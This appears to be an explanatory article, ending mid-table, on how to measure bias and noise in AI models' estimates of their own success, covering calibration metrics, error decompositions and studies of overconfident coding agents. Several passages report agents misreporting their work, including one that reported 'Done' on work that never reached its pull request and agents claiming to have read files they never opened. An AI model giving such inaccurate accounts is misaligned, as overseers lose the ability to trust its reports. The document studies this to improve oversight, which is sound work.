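# Bias and noise in AI systems' assessments of their own work

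## What models are asked about their own work, and how the answers are scored

A self-assessment is a statement that an AI model makes about its own performance, such as how likely it is to succeed, what score its work will get, or whether the job is done. These statements matter most with coding agents, language models that read files, edit code and run commands on their own for minutes or hours. Checking everything an agent did is slow, so people often rely on the agent's own account to decide whether to look further.

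*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a software engineer wants an error in an authentication service fixed. An agent that has looked through the code but changed nothing estimates a 72% chance of success. Another, which follows the fix as it is being written, estimates 78%. When the patch is ready, a reviewing agent finds it correct and complete and estimates 92%, while a reviewer told to look for bugs still estimates 85%. The patch then fails its hidden tests, which score an agent's work and which the agent cannot see. Separate agents made these estimates, but all of them ran on the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the patch, so the estimates count as the model's assessments of itself.

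A single miss like this shows little about the agent's judgment. If patches pass 92% of the time when the agent says 92%, eight in a hundred will still fail, and this could be one of them. Or the agent might say something near 90% about almost every patch, good or bad. It might judge most code fairly but misread this particular repository every time it is asked. Or the 92% might be a fluke, and the agent might say 60% on the next try. Detecting an average bias requires many tasks, while measuring how much the answers vary requires asking the same question about the same patch repeatedly. Over a hundred tasks, reviewers built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex expected 73% of patches to pass and 35% did, so their estimates were clearly too high on average. But we can't use that average to distinguish a misreading that recurs on one task from a stray answer.

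### Four kinds of self-assessment

The simplest question to ask a model about its own work is how likely it is to succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for their probability of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks, had the same models attempt the tasks separately, and compared the stated probabilities with the results.

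Plenty of engineering work has no pass mark, though. A database engine, for example, can nearly always be made a little faster, so the natural question is what score the work will get, or what share of the hidden tests it will pass. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) set 26 engineering tasks of 4 to 18 hours each and had fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, forecast their scores on hidden cases from the logs of their own runs. The error is measured in points, and the forecasts were 21 points too high on average.

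Forecasts of duration need a different scoring method. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents "How long will it take you to complete this task" and timed them in separate runs. An error of ten minutes is small for a day's work but large for a one-minute question, so they scored the ratio of forecast to runtime. Suppose an agent forecasts 30 minutes for a job that takes 10, and 5 minutes for a job that takes 15. Both forecasts are off by a factor of three, but the geometric mean of the ratios, 3 and 1/3, is exactly 1, so the average shows no bias despite the large errors. An agent that overestimates how long a task will take is underestimating its own speed. Most of the forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected erred in that direction, as did the pre-task estimates in Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026).

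A claim of completion is usually unprompted and appears in the agent's final message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the work never reached the pull request.

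The standard for judging an agent's claims is partly a choice. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) check the agent's final message against its transcript and do not score the quality of the work. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened has overclaimed, even if its review is right. One could also treat "done" as a report of 100% and compare it with the outcome, but a report of 100% can only be too high. The opposite error would appear only where an agent called finished work unfinished.

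Some self-ratings, such as a model's rating of its effort, have no true value to compare them with, so their bias can't be measured. They can only be judged by how well they distinguish failures from successes. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) covers ratings of effort and ability alongside stated confidence, and the effort and ability ratings often predicted failure better than confidence did.

### Before, during and after the work

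When a model is asked before starting a task whether it will succeed, the attempt could still go many ways, so its answer should estimate how often it would succeed over repeated attempts. Once the model has written a patch, its answer is about whether that particular patch works.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied two kinds of self-assessment at the AI company Anthropic, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question and then state the probability that its answer was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, using the share of correct answers among 30 samples as the true probability. These predictions were good on trivia, which the training had covered. On other material, such as arithmetic and code, they still helped distinguish questions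 the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but the predicted probabilities were often far from the actual rates of correct answers.

Those questions could be answered with a line of text, a worked sum or a short program. Research has since moved to agent tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, so models can also be asked for estimates partway through. Kaddour and colleagues present their work as extending the 2022 question from "do I know?" to "will I succeed?". They asked for estimates when 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps were done. Barkan and colleagues asked more often on a set of 500 software repairs, after every tool call (each command or file operation), up to 70 per task, and once more after the agent had submitted its answer.

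When a model is asked to predict its success before attempting a task, researchers have to keep it from starting the task early. Kaddour and colleagues let the forecasting agent read the repository but not run or change any code, since an agent that could try out a fix might anchor on its own half-finished solution. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, so on short tasks they can finish the solution before estimating their chance of success. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero for their Python tasks.

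### Scoring the answers

Suppose an agent writes ten patches and estimates the chance that each will pass. It gives five of them a 90% chance, and three of those pass. It gives the other five a 60% chance, and two of those pass. All the usual measures can be calculated from these figures.

**Signed error** is the report minus the actual result, with a pass counting as 100% and a failure as 0%. The agent's mean report is 75% and its success rate is 50%, so its average signed error is +25 percentage points.

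Directional bias is the average signed error, confidence minus accuracy, over many tasks. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on several sets of questions. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a signed error of +9 percentage points.

**Calibration** is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so claims given a 70% probability should come true 70% of the time. The agent is badly calibrated, since its 90% claims came true 60% of the time and its 60% claims came true 40% of the time.

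**Expected calibration error** (ECE) turns those gaps into one number. One sorts the reports into bins by level, takes the absolute gap between mean report and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the reports:

ECE = Σ (share of reports in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − mean report in the bin|

The agent's gaps are 30 and 20 points, and each bin holds half the reports, so its ECE is 25 points, which usually appears in papers as 0.25.

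ECE equals the signed error here only because both gaps are positive. If the agent had said 90% and 30%, with three of five patches passing in each group, the signed error would be zero and the ECE would be 30 points. ECE uses absolute values, which discard the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues report overconfidence separately. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for reports of exactly 100%, whereas Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. With few tasks, chance alone produces gaps: ten well-calibrated claims of 70% will often yield six or eight successes, so small differences in ECE on a hundred tasks deserve little weight.

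The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. A 90% report scores 0.01 if the patch passes and 0.81 if it fails, and a 60% report scores 0.16 or 0.36. The average over the ten patches is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10, or about 0.31.

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. An agent that said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than this agent's score. Because the Brier score squares each error, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Bias and noise therefore both raise the score, and you can't tell from a bad score alone which of them caused it.

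**Discrimination** is how well the reports separate successes from failures, regardless of the reports' average level. The usual measure is **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. For example, five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. If the success has the higher report in 9 pairs and the reports tie in 12, the AUROC is (9 + 12/2) / 25 = 0.60.

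An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The measure "is indifferent to calibration", as Kadavath and colleagues put it, because it depends only on whether an agent gives its successes higher probabilities than its failures. An agent that gives a success 90% and a failure 60% scores the same on that pair as one that gives them 9% and 6%.

### Calibrated, and still unable to tell

Calibration and discrimination can come apart completely. The table scores the agent above and two others on the same ten patches.

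| Reports on the ten patches | Signed error (points) | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five (three pass), 60% on five (two pass) | +25 | 25 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the five that pass, 85% on the five that fail | +40 | 45 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The agent that gives every patch an estimate of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a reviewer decide which patches to check. The agent that gives either 95% or 85% is very overconfident and has the worst figures in the table on three of the four measures. A reviewer who noticed the pattern could still sort every patch correctly with a cut-off at 90%.

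After recalibration, the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study came close to the always-50% case. They initially had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from past reports to past outcomes, reduced the ECE to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because a rising curve shifts the reports without changing their order. The corrected probabilities were about right on average but were still little help in predicting which patches would fail.

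### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists call overconfidence. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has *overestimated* her performance. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has *overplaced* herself. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty. When researchers ask people for ranges they are 90% sure contain a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

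The subject here is overestimation, which does not imply overplacement. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores while ranking themselves below others. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) looked for overplacement in language models by having a model answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and comparing its overconfidence in those roles with its overconfidence as itself.

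Overprecision is harder to exclude because, as Moore and Healy point out, a question about a single item mixes it with overestimation. An agent that is 92% confident that a failing patch works has both overrated its work and been too sure of its verdict. A forecast with a range can separate the two. The models that Cole and colleagues tested gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time but did so in 55% of runs. The score fell below the range in 44% of runs and above it in about 1%. Overprecision alone would make the ranges too narrow and cause misses on both sides, so most of these misses came from ranges that were too high.

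## How an error is divided into bias and noise

Suppose an agent would fix a bug in 60% of its attempts. Someone asks it three times for its chance of success, and it says 85%, 75% and 80%. Its answers average 80%, which is 20 points too high, and individual answers differ from that average by up to 5 points. If the agent's estimates are 12 points too high on average over a large set of tasks, then 12 of the 20 points are its usual overconfidence and the other 8 are specific to this bug.

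To write this in general, let p_i be the true success rate on task i, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed if the agent could try the task many times. When someone asks about task i for the r-th time, the error is

report − p_i = m + b_i + e_ir

Here m is the directional bias, the average error over all tasks and repetitions. The task-specific error b_i is the average error on task i minus m. The run-to-run noise e_ir is the difference between a single answer and the agent's average answer on that task. In the example, m is 12 points, b is 8 points, and e takes the values +5, −5 and 0 points.

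Squaring the right-hand side gives m², b_i² and e_ir², plus cross terms that multiply two different parts together. By definition, the b_i average to zero over the tasks, and the e_ir average to zero over the repetitions on each task. The cross terms therefore average to zero as well, which leaves

mean squared error = m² + variance of b_i + variance of e_ir

This holds for any distribution of errors, but the values of m and b_i depend on the choice of tasks. If an experimenter adds fifty very hard tasks on which the agent is far too confident, m goes up and every b_i changes, even though the agent answers exactly as before. The same formula works for predicted scores, with the true average score in place of p_i, and for durations, using the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to runtime.

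### Three agents with the same squared error

Three imaginary agents estimate the pass rates of four tasks, whose true rates are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Agent A always adds 0.2 to the true rate. Agent B adds or subtracts 0.2 at random each time it makes an estimate. Agent C always estimates 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, in that order.

| Agent | Reports on the four tasks | m² | Variance of b_i | Variance of e_ir | Mean squared error |
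|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B | 0 or 0.4, 0.2 or 0.6, 0.4 or 0.8, 0.6 or 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Every report from every agent is off by exactly 0.2, so the mean squared errors are equal. Subtracting 0.2 from A's reports makes them exact, but subtracting a constant from B's or C's would not reduce the mean squared error, because their errors already average zero.

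Asking B several times and averaging its answers gives a more accurate assessment. The variance of an average of independent errors is inversely proportional to their number, so four answers cut B's mean squared error from 0.04 to 0.01. The answers have to be independent, and an agent asked four times in one conversation can see its first answer and may repeat it. Averaging does not help A or C, which give the same answer every time.

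Neither remedy works on C, and C is also perfectly calibrated. It reports 0.4 for the tasks with true rates of 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4, and 0.6 for the tasks with true rates of 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.6. Recalibration can't help either, because any formula that uses only C's report must return the same number for a task that usually fails and one that usually passes. To improve, C would need more information about the tasks themselves.

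### What chance in the outcome adds

An experimenter seldom knows the true pass rate. Usually the agent attempts each task once, and the experimenter compares the report with a single pass or fail. If the true rate is p and the report is q, the expected squared difference between report and outcome is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term is the variance of the outcome. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves a general version of this identity and notes that no predictor can reduce the error below this variance.

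For the four tasks, p(1 − p) is 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which averages 0.20. All three agents therefore have an expected Brier score of 0.24, and an agent that knew the true rates exactly would have an expected score of 0.20. Five-sixths of each agent's expected score comes from chance variation in the attempts' outcomes rather than from errors in its self-assessment.

This makes Brier scores hard to compare across sets of tasks. The psychologist J. Frank Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, gives the example of two diagnosticians with scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients have the disease, so reporting 10% for every patient would score 0.09, which is better than the diagnostician did. Among the second diagnostician's patients, 45% have the disease, and reporting 45% for every patient would score 0.2475, slightly worse than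 the diagnostician did. A coding agent that passes nearly all of its tasks can likewise get a low Brier score without being able to predict which tasks it will fail.

For a finished patch, the true rate is 1 or 0 (unless the hidden tests give inconsistent results), so the chance term is zero. A Brier score of 0.24 could reflect quite good judgment in an agent that hasn't started work, but on finished patches the same score consists entirely of errors in the reports.

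### Which experiments can measure which part

One answer and one attempt on each of many tasks are enough to estimate the directional bias, because the luck and the noise average out, though slowly. B's report typically differs from a single outcome by about 0.49, so the average difference over 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The 38-point gap that Kaddour and colleagues found on a hundred patches is far larger, but a 3-point gap on as many tasks could easily be due to chance.

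Repeating the question reveals run-to-run noise even if nobody knows the outcome. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made this point about human judgment in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. If the judgments of one case vary, their errors vary too, whatever the right answer is.

Task-specific error takes the most repetition to measure. The experimenter has to repeat the question to average out the noise, and the agent has to repeat the task to give an estimate of its true success rate. With ten attempts at a task whose true success rate is 50%, the observed rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points, so a perfectly accurate report could easily look 16 points wrong.

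Estimating only the average size of the task-specific errors, and not the error on each task, takes fewer answers and attempts. The experimenter collects two independent answers and two independent attempts per task, scores the first answer against the first attempt and the second answer against the second, multiplies the two errors, and averages the products over many tasks. Noise and luck are independent between the two pairs, so they cancel out in the average, leaving m² plus the variance of b_i.

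| Design, over many tasks | What it can estimate |
|---|---|
| One answer, one attempt | Directional bias |
| Repeated answers, no outcomes | Run-to-run noise |
| Repeated answers, one attempt | Directional bias and run-to-run noise, with task-specific error mixed up with luck |
| One answer, repeated attempts | Directional bias, and the sum of task-specific error and run-to-run noise |
| Repeated answers, repeated attempts | All three parts |

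For finished patches the hidden tests settle the truth, so repeating the question is enough.

In *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reviewers read case notes and rated how preventable each death was. In the British study, which used a graded scale, differences between cases accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings and differences between reviewers for 14%. The remaining 58% combined disagreement between reviewers over particular cases with variation between repeat readings of the same notes by the same reviewer. Because no reviewer rated the same case twice, these two sources can't be separated, and the 58% doesn't show how much a reviewer's ratings would change on a second reading.

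### Two meanings of "bias"

Researchers use the word "bias" for two different quantities in this split.

Some use "bias" to mean the average lean across tasks, which is m. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on scenarios where they had to infer a probability. Fourteen leaned towards optimism, by 4.2 to 16.6 on the benchmark's skew measure, and the other two, both Anthropic models, leaned towards pessimism, by 5.1 and 7.7. The lean was zero when the scenario stated the probability. *Verification Mirage* (2026) also reports a signed bias, in models that check answers to questions about medical images. A disproportionate share of their mistakes came from accepting wrong answers. Kahneman, too, defines bias as the average of errors, although he also uses the word for the psychological mechanisms that cause them.

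Others use "bias" for any error that persists when a model repeats a task, in either direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family each question at least 30 times. They divided a model's error on each question into the squared error of its average answer, which they call bias², and the variance of its answers around that average. They studied errors in the work itself, such as wrong answers and failed unit tests, but the arithmetic is the same for self-assessments. Their bias on task i corresponds to m + b_i, and the average of its square over the tasks is m² plus the variance of b_i. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, also use the word this way, for cases where a model keeps ranking a wrong solution above a right one.

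Agent C has no bias in the first sense and nothing but bias in the second. So if a paper finds that most of a model's error is bias, the model could be overconfident, or it could be wrong in both directions and merely consistent about it. (There is a third usage in the machine-learning literature, as Hägele and colleagues point out. Bias and variance there usually describe what happens when one retrains a model with different data or random seeds, whereas they kept the model fixed and repeated the question.)

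The second meaning also causes trouble when the outcome depends on luck. Hägele and colleagues assume that the target has no randomness, which is reasonable for a question with a fixed right answer but would be wrong for forecasts of success. Suppose an experimenter asks agent B about each task many times but scores every answer against the same single attempt. The luck of that attempt is the same at every repetition, so the calculation counts it as bias. B's Brier score of 0.24 would appear to consist of 0.20 bias and 0.04 noise, although the only error in B's reports is noise.

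### Murphy's and Yates's decompositions

The standard ways of breaking down a Brier score are older than language models, and they need only one answer and one outcome per task. Allan Murphy's version, which Yates describes as the most widely used in psychology, groups the tasks by the probability that the forecaster stated:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is d(1 − d), where d is the overall pass rate. Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the pass rate among the tasks that received it, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between those pass rates and d. It is high when tasks given different probabilities pass at very different rates.

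Yates's covariance decomposition groups the tasks by outcome. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995), which applied it to prognoses by physicians, patients and patients' surrogates, names its main components bias, slope and scatter. Bias is the mean report minus d, so it estimates m. Slope is the mean report on tasks that passed minus the mean report on tasks that failed. Scatter is the variance of the reports among tasks with the same outcome. With a little rearranging, Yates's formula becomes

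Brier score = bias² + scatter + d(1 − d)(1 − slope)²

The table gives the expected values for the imaginary agents over many tasks like the four above. It also includes an agent that reports the true rates and one that always reports 0.5. Uncertainty is 0.25 for all the agents.

| Agent | Reliability | Resolution | Bias | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 0.2 too high) | 0.04 | 0.05 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
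| B (0.2 too high or low at random) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| C (0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| True rates | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In Murphy's decomposition, A's error goes entirely into reliability, though squaring hides its direction, and C's goes entirely into lost resolution. The error from B's noise is split equally between the two. *Weighted brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that Murphy's method also needs rounded forecasts, because otherwise hardly any two tasks share the same stated probability. Grouping unequal forecasts together then leaves a remainder, and Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe add terms to account for it in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*.

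Yates's version keeps the direction of the bias and works with unrounded forecasts. Its scatter can come from real differences between tasks as well as from noise. Even the agent that reports the true rates has a scatter of 0.04, because a task with a pass rate of 0.4 and one with a pass rate of 0.8 can both happen to pass. Yates's suggestion to read scatter as the forecaster's response to things unrelated to the event is therefore only sometimes right.

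Neither decomposition separates task-specific error from run-to-run noise. An agent could add or subtract 0.2 at random when it first sees a task, then repeat that answer whenever it sees the task again. Over many tasks, every figure in its row of the table would match B's. But averaging repeated answers wouldn't reduce this agent's error, while it would remove most of B's.

Yates's own experiment shows that bias can be a small part of a forecaster's error. He asked 38 volunteers at two universities in Michigan to forecast 20 college basketball games, and on average they put the home team's chances about 14 points too low. The best forecaster had a Brier score of 0.18, one near the middle had 0.24, and the worst had 0.37. Their biases were similar, at −16, −15 and −12 points, and the worst forecaster had the smallest. They differed mainly in slope, which is the average chance a forecaster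 gave home teams that won minus the average chance given to home teams that lost. The slope was 28 points for the best forecaster, 3 for the one near the middle, and −8 for the worst, who on average gave higher chances to the home teams that lost.

### Flat reports and missing information

The agent that always gives 0.5 has errors of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 on the four tasks. These errors average zero and stay the same when the agent repeats an assessment, so its whole mean squared error of 0.05 is task-specific error in the three-part split. If it always gave 0.8, it would have the same task-specific error plus a directional bias of 0.3.

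The errors of a flat report vary from task to task because the tasks differ and the agent doesn't account for this. They average out across tasks, but they aren't noise, because the report itself never varies. Asking again or averaging over more answers would produce the same number.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) builds this distinction into a model of forecasting and explains it with two tosses of a fair coin. The forecaster has to give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25% every time. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The variation in these forecasts is all information, because it is correlated with the outcome. If the forecaster instead hears the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, the forecasts are again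 0% or 50%, with the same average and variance, but the variation is all noise.

In the model, an event happens when a hidden, normally distributed quantity Z* is above zero. The forecaster works from an imperfect reading of it, Z. Bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*. Information is the covariance of Z and Z*, which runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. The forecaster's stated probability is Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

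Satopää and colleagues chose the hidden scale because it has no upper or lower limit. On the probability scale, bias and noise limit each other. Agent A couldn't add 0.2 to a true rate of 0.9. If an agent's answers to a question average 95%, their variance can be at most 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for answers that average 50%, so a very overconfident agent will tend to look consistent too.

As an extreme case, suppose that half of the events happen and a forecaster knows nothing about which ones. If the forecaster is infinitely noisy, they say 0% or 100% at random and have a Brier score of 0.5. Without the noise, they say 50% every time and score 0.25, and they would need information about the events to reach zero.

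"Noise" in this model means any variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, so it includes run-to-run noise but also variation that would recur exactly if one asked again. If an AI system always gave longer patches a higher chance of success, and length had nothing to do with success, Satopää and colleagues would call that noise, while the three-part split would call it task-specific error. They also classify overconfidence, meaning forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100%, as noise, because random error pushes forecasts towards the extremes. It does this with agent B, which is right only 80% of the time when it forecasts 100%. They use "bias" to mean a consistent over- or underestimate of the probability, which is closer to m.

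Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Eliminating noise would have cut the Brier scores of their comparison groups by roughly half, and eliminating bias or supplying the missing information would have cut them by roughly a quarter each. A training course meant to correct biases worked almost entirely by reducing noise. These estimates describe groups of forecasters, not individuals, and the researchers acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic effects that the model leaves out.

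*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) used the same model to compare versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules as the reward. It pooled five answers to each question. Training on the Brier score produced the largest gain in information but reduced noise only a little. Noise reduction contributed much more when the reward was a logarithmic score.

A forecast of 50% is also ambiguous. Yates's volunteers gave forecasts closer to 50% when they felt they knew little about the teams, but someone with strong evidence on both sides might have given the same figure. Asking the volunteers to rate how much they knew didn't resolve this, because their ratings had almost no correlation with the accuracy of their forecasts.

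### Noise between judges

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein write mostly about organisations where many people make the same kind of decision, such as judges passing sentence. They also start from an equation in which mean squared error is bias squared plus noise squared, but by noise they mainly mean disagreement between people.

Noise can be divided further into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one judge is harsher than another overall. Pattern noise arises when judges differ over particular cases, as when a generally harsh judge is lenient towards white-collar criminals. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies this division to radiation oncology, gives the formula total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². It treats occasion noise, which comes from passing influences such as fatigue, as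 part of pattern noise.

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, measured level noise as the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. For pattern noise, they used a measure based on disagreement within each case, because the obvious measure, the standard deviation of the cases' average labels, isn't zero even when everyone agrees. If all annotators call the same 60 of 100 sentences plausible and the other 40 implausible, that standard deviation is 0.49.

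When the judges are AI models, level noise is the spread of the models' directional biases. The lasting part of pattern noise is the difference between their task-specific errors, and occasion noise is run-to-run noise. An error that every model makes on the same task is part of the bias on that task rather than noise, because the models agree.

*OptimismBench* reports a similar analysis, which attributed 35% of the variance in skew scores to the model, 24% to the scenario and 4% to the subject area. The model's share corresponds to level noise. The remaining 37% combines pattern noise with occasion noise, as in the hospital reviews.

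For someone who relies on a single model, level noise turns into directional bias. Whether the reports will lean high or low is uncertain before the model is chosen, but the lean is fixed afterwards, so the user can measure and subtract it. Relying on one model also limits what averaging can do. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that simple averages of human forecasts improve accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Those averages combined different people, whose individual leanings and misreadings could partly cancel. Averaging repeated answers from one model removes only the run-to-run noise, because the answers share the same leanings and misreadings.

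## Experiments that ask for a probability of success

A probability of success is easy to collect because the experimenter needs only one estimate per task and a pass or fail to compare it with. In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues collected these estimates from models in Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues did the same with three coding agents on much harder tasks. In both studies, the estimates that each model gave before starting work were, on average, higher than its actual success rate. The studies differ on whether the estimates help identify which tasks will fail.

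### Short Python tasks

The 1,140 Python tasks come from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and each requires writing one function that matches a short description. Barkan and colleagues told each model to predict its success without solving the problem. They added that the model might have to attempt the problem later, and that failing after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". They wanted careful estimates but deliberately did not tell the models to avoid overconfidence.

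Every model still overestimated its success rate. The Claude models overestimated steadily less as their general capability rose, while the Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). Most of the Claude models did this less well than several of the Llama and GPT models, though the Claude models seemed to improve with capability.

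These are quick judgments made without hidden reasoning. They also come from a single prompt with no consequences attached, so they don't show whether a model would lower its estimates after seeing itself fail.

### Contracts worth a dollar

Barkan and colleagues cast the model as a software contractor and offered it nine BigCodeBench tasks, one at a time. For each task, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, gained $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for an incorrect one, and was told the result. The full history stayed in the conversation, and the researchers told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

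The experimenters fixed the chance of success at 50%. They took 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed, and built one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later, so they got slightly adjusted sequences. A model that accepted or declined every contract would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Because the experiment left out tasks that only some models had solved, the good contracts were probably easier to recognise than they would be in ordinary work.

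By the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat but cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Their AUROCs had risen only slightly, so better discrimination explains little of the gain, most of which came from accepting fewer contracts.

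That may seem odd, because declining contracts at random earns nothing. With half of the contracts solvable,

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 5 cents per contract. If it instead accepts 70% and 30%, it earns 20 cents. The same stated probabilities can produce both results if the model changes only how high a probability it requires before accepting. The models could already tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones to some extent, but they gained little from this while accepting nearly everything.

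Barkan and colleagues attribute the caution to risk aversion. They found that each model's decisions closely followed a cut-off in its stated probability, which could vary with its winnings so far. At the cut-off the model should be indifferent, so if p is the cut-off, w the winnings and u the value the model places on money,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

A contractor who cared only about average earnings would accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. With no winnings yet, a cut-off of 80% would mean that losing a dollar matters four times as much to the contractor as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse by this measure, and their decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated.

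A model that had learned to discount its own estimates, treating "80%" as a 50% chance, would behave the same way, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the models' decisions improved much more than the probabilities they reported, so someone who looked only at those probabilities would have missed most of the learning.

### Estimates after every step

In the third experiment, ten models worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real code repositories, and gave a new estimate after every tool call. For most models, the estimates did not improve as the models gained information about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

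Four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off) distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting their work than after the first tool call. Among the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early on and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so confidence on the failed tasks caught up only later. AUROC recovered for several of these models when they were asked to reflect on the finished repair. Models with hidden reasoning were no less overconfident than the others and no better at distinguishing successes from failures, so the lack of hidden reasoning in the Python experiment may not have mattered much.

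### A hundred harder repairs

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 27% and Gemini 3 Pro passed 22%. Agents built on the same three models estimated the chance of success before and after the work. The average estimate after the work was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro.

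| Model | Estimate | Average excess (points) | ECE (points) | Brier score | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before the work | +35 | 35 | 0.33 | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) |
| | After the work | +39 | 42 | 0.40 | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) |
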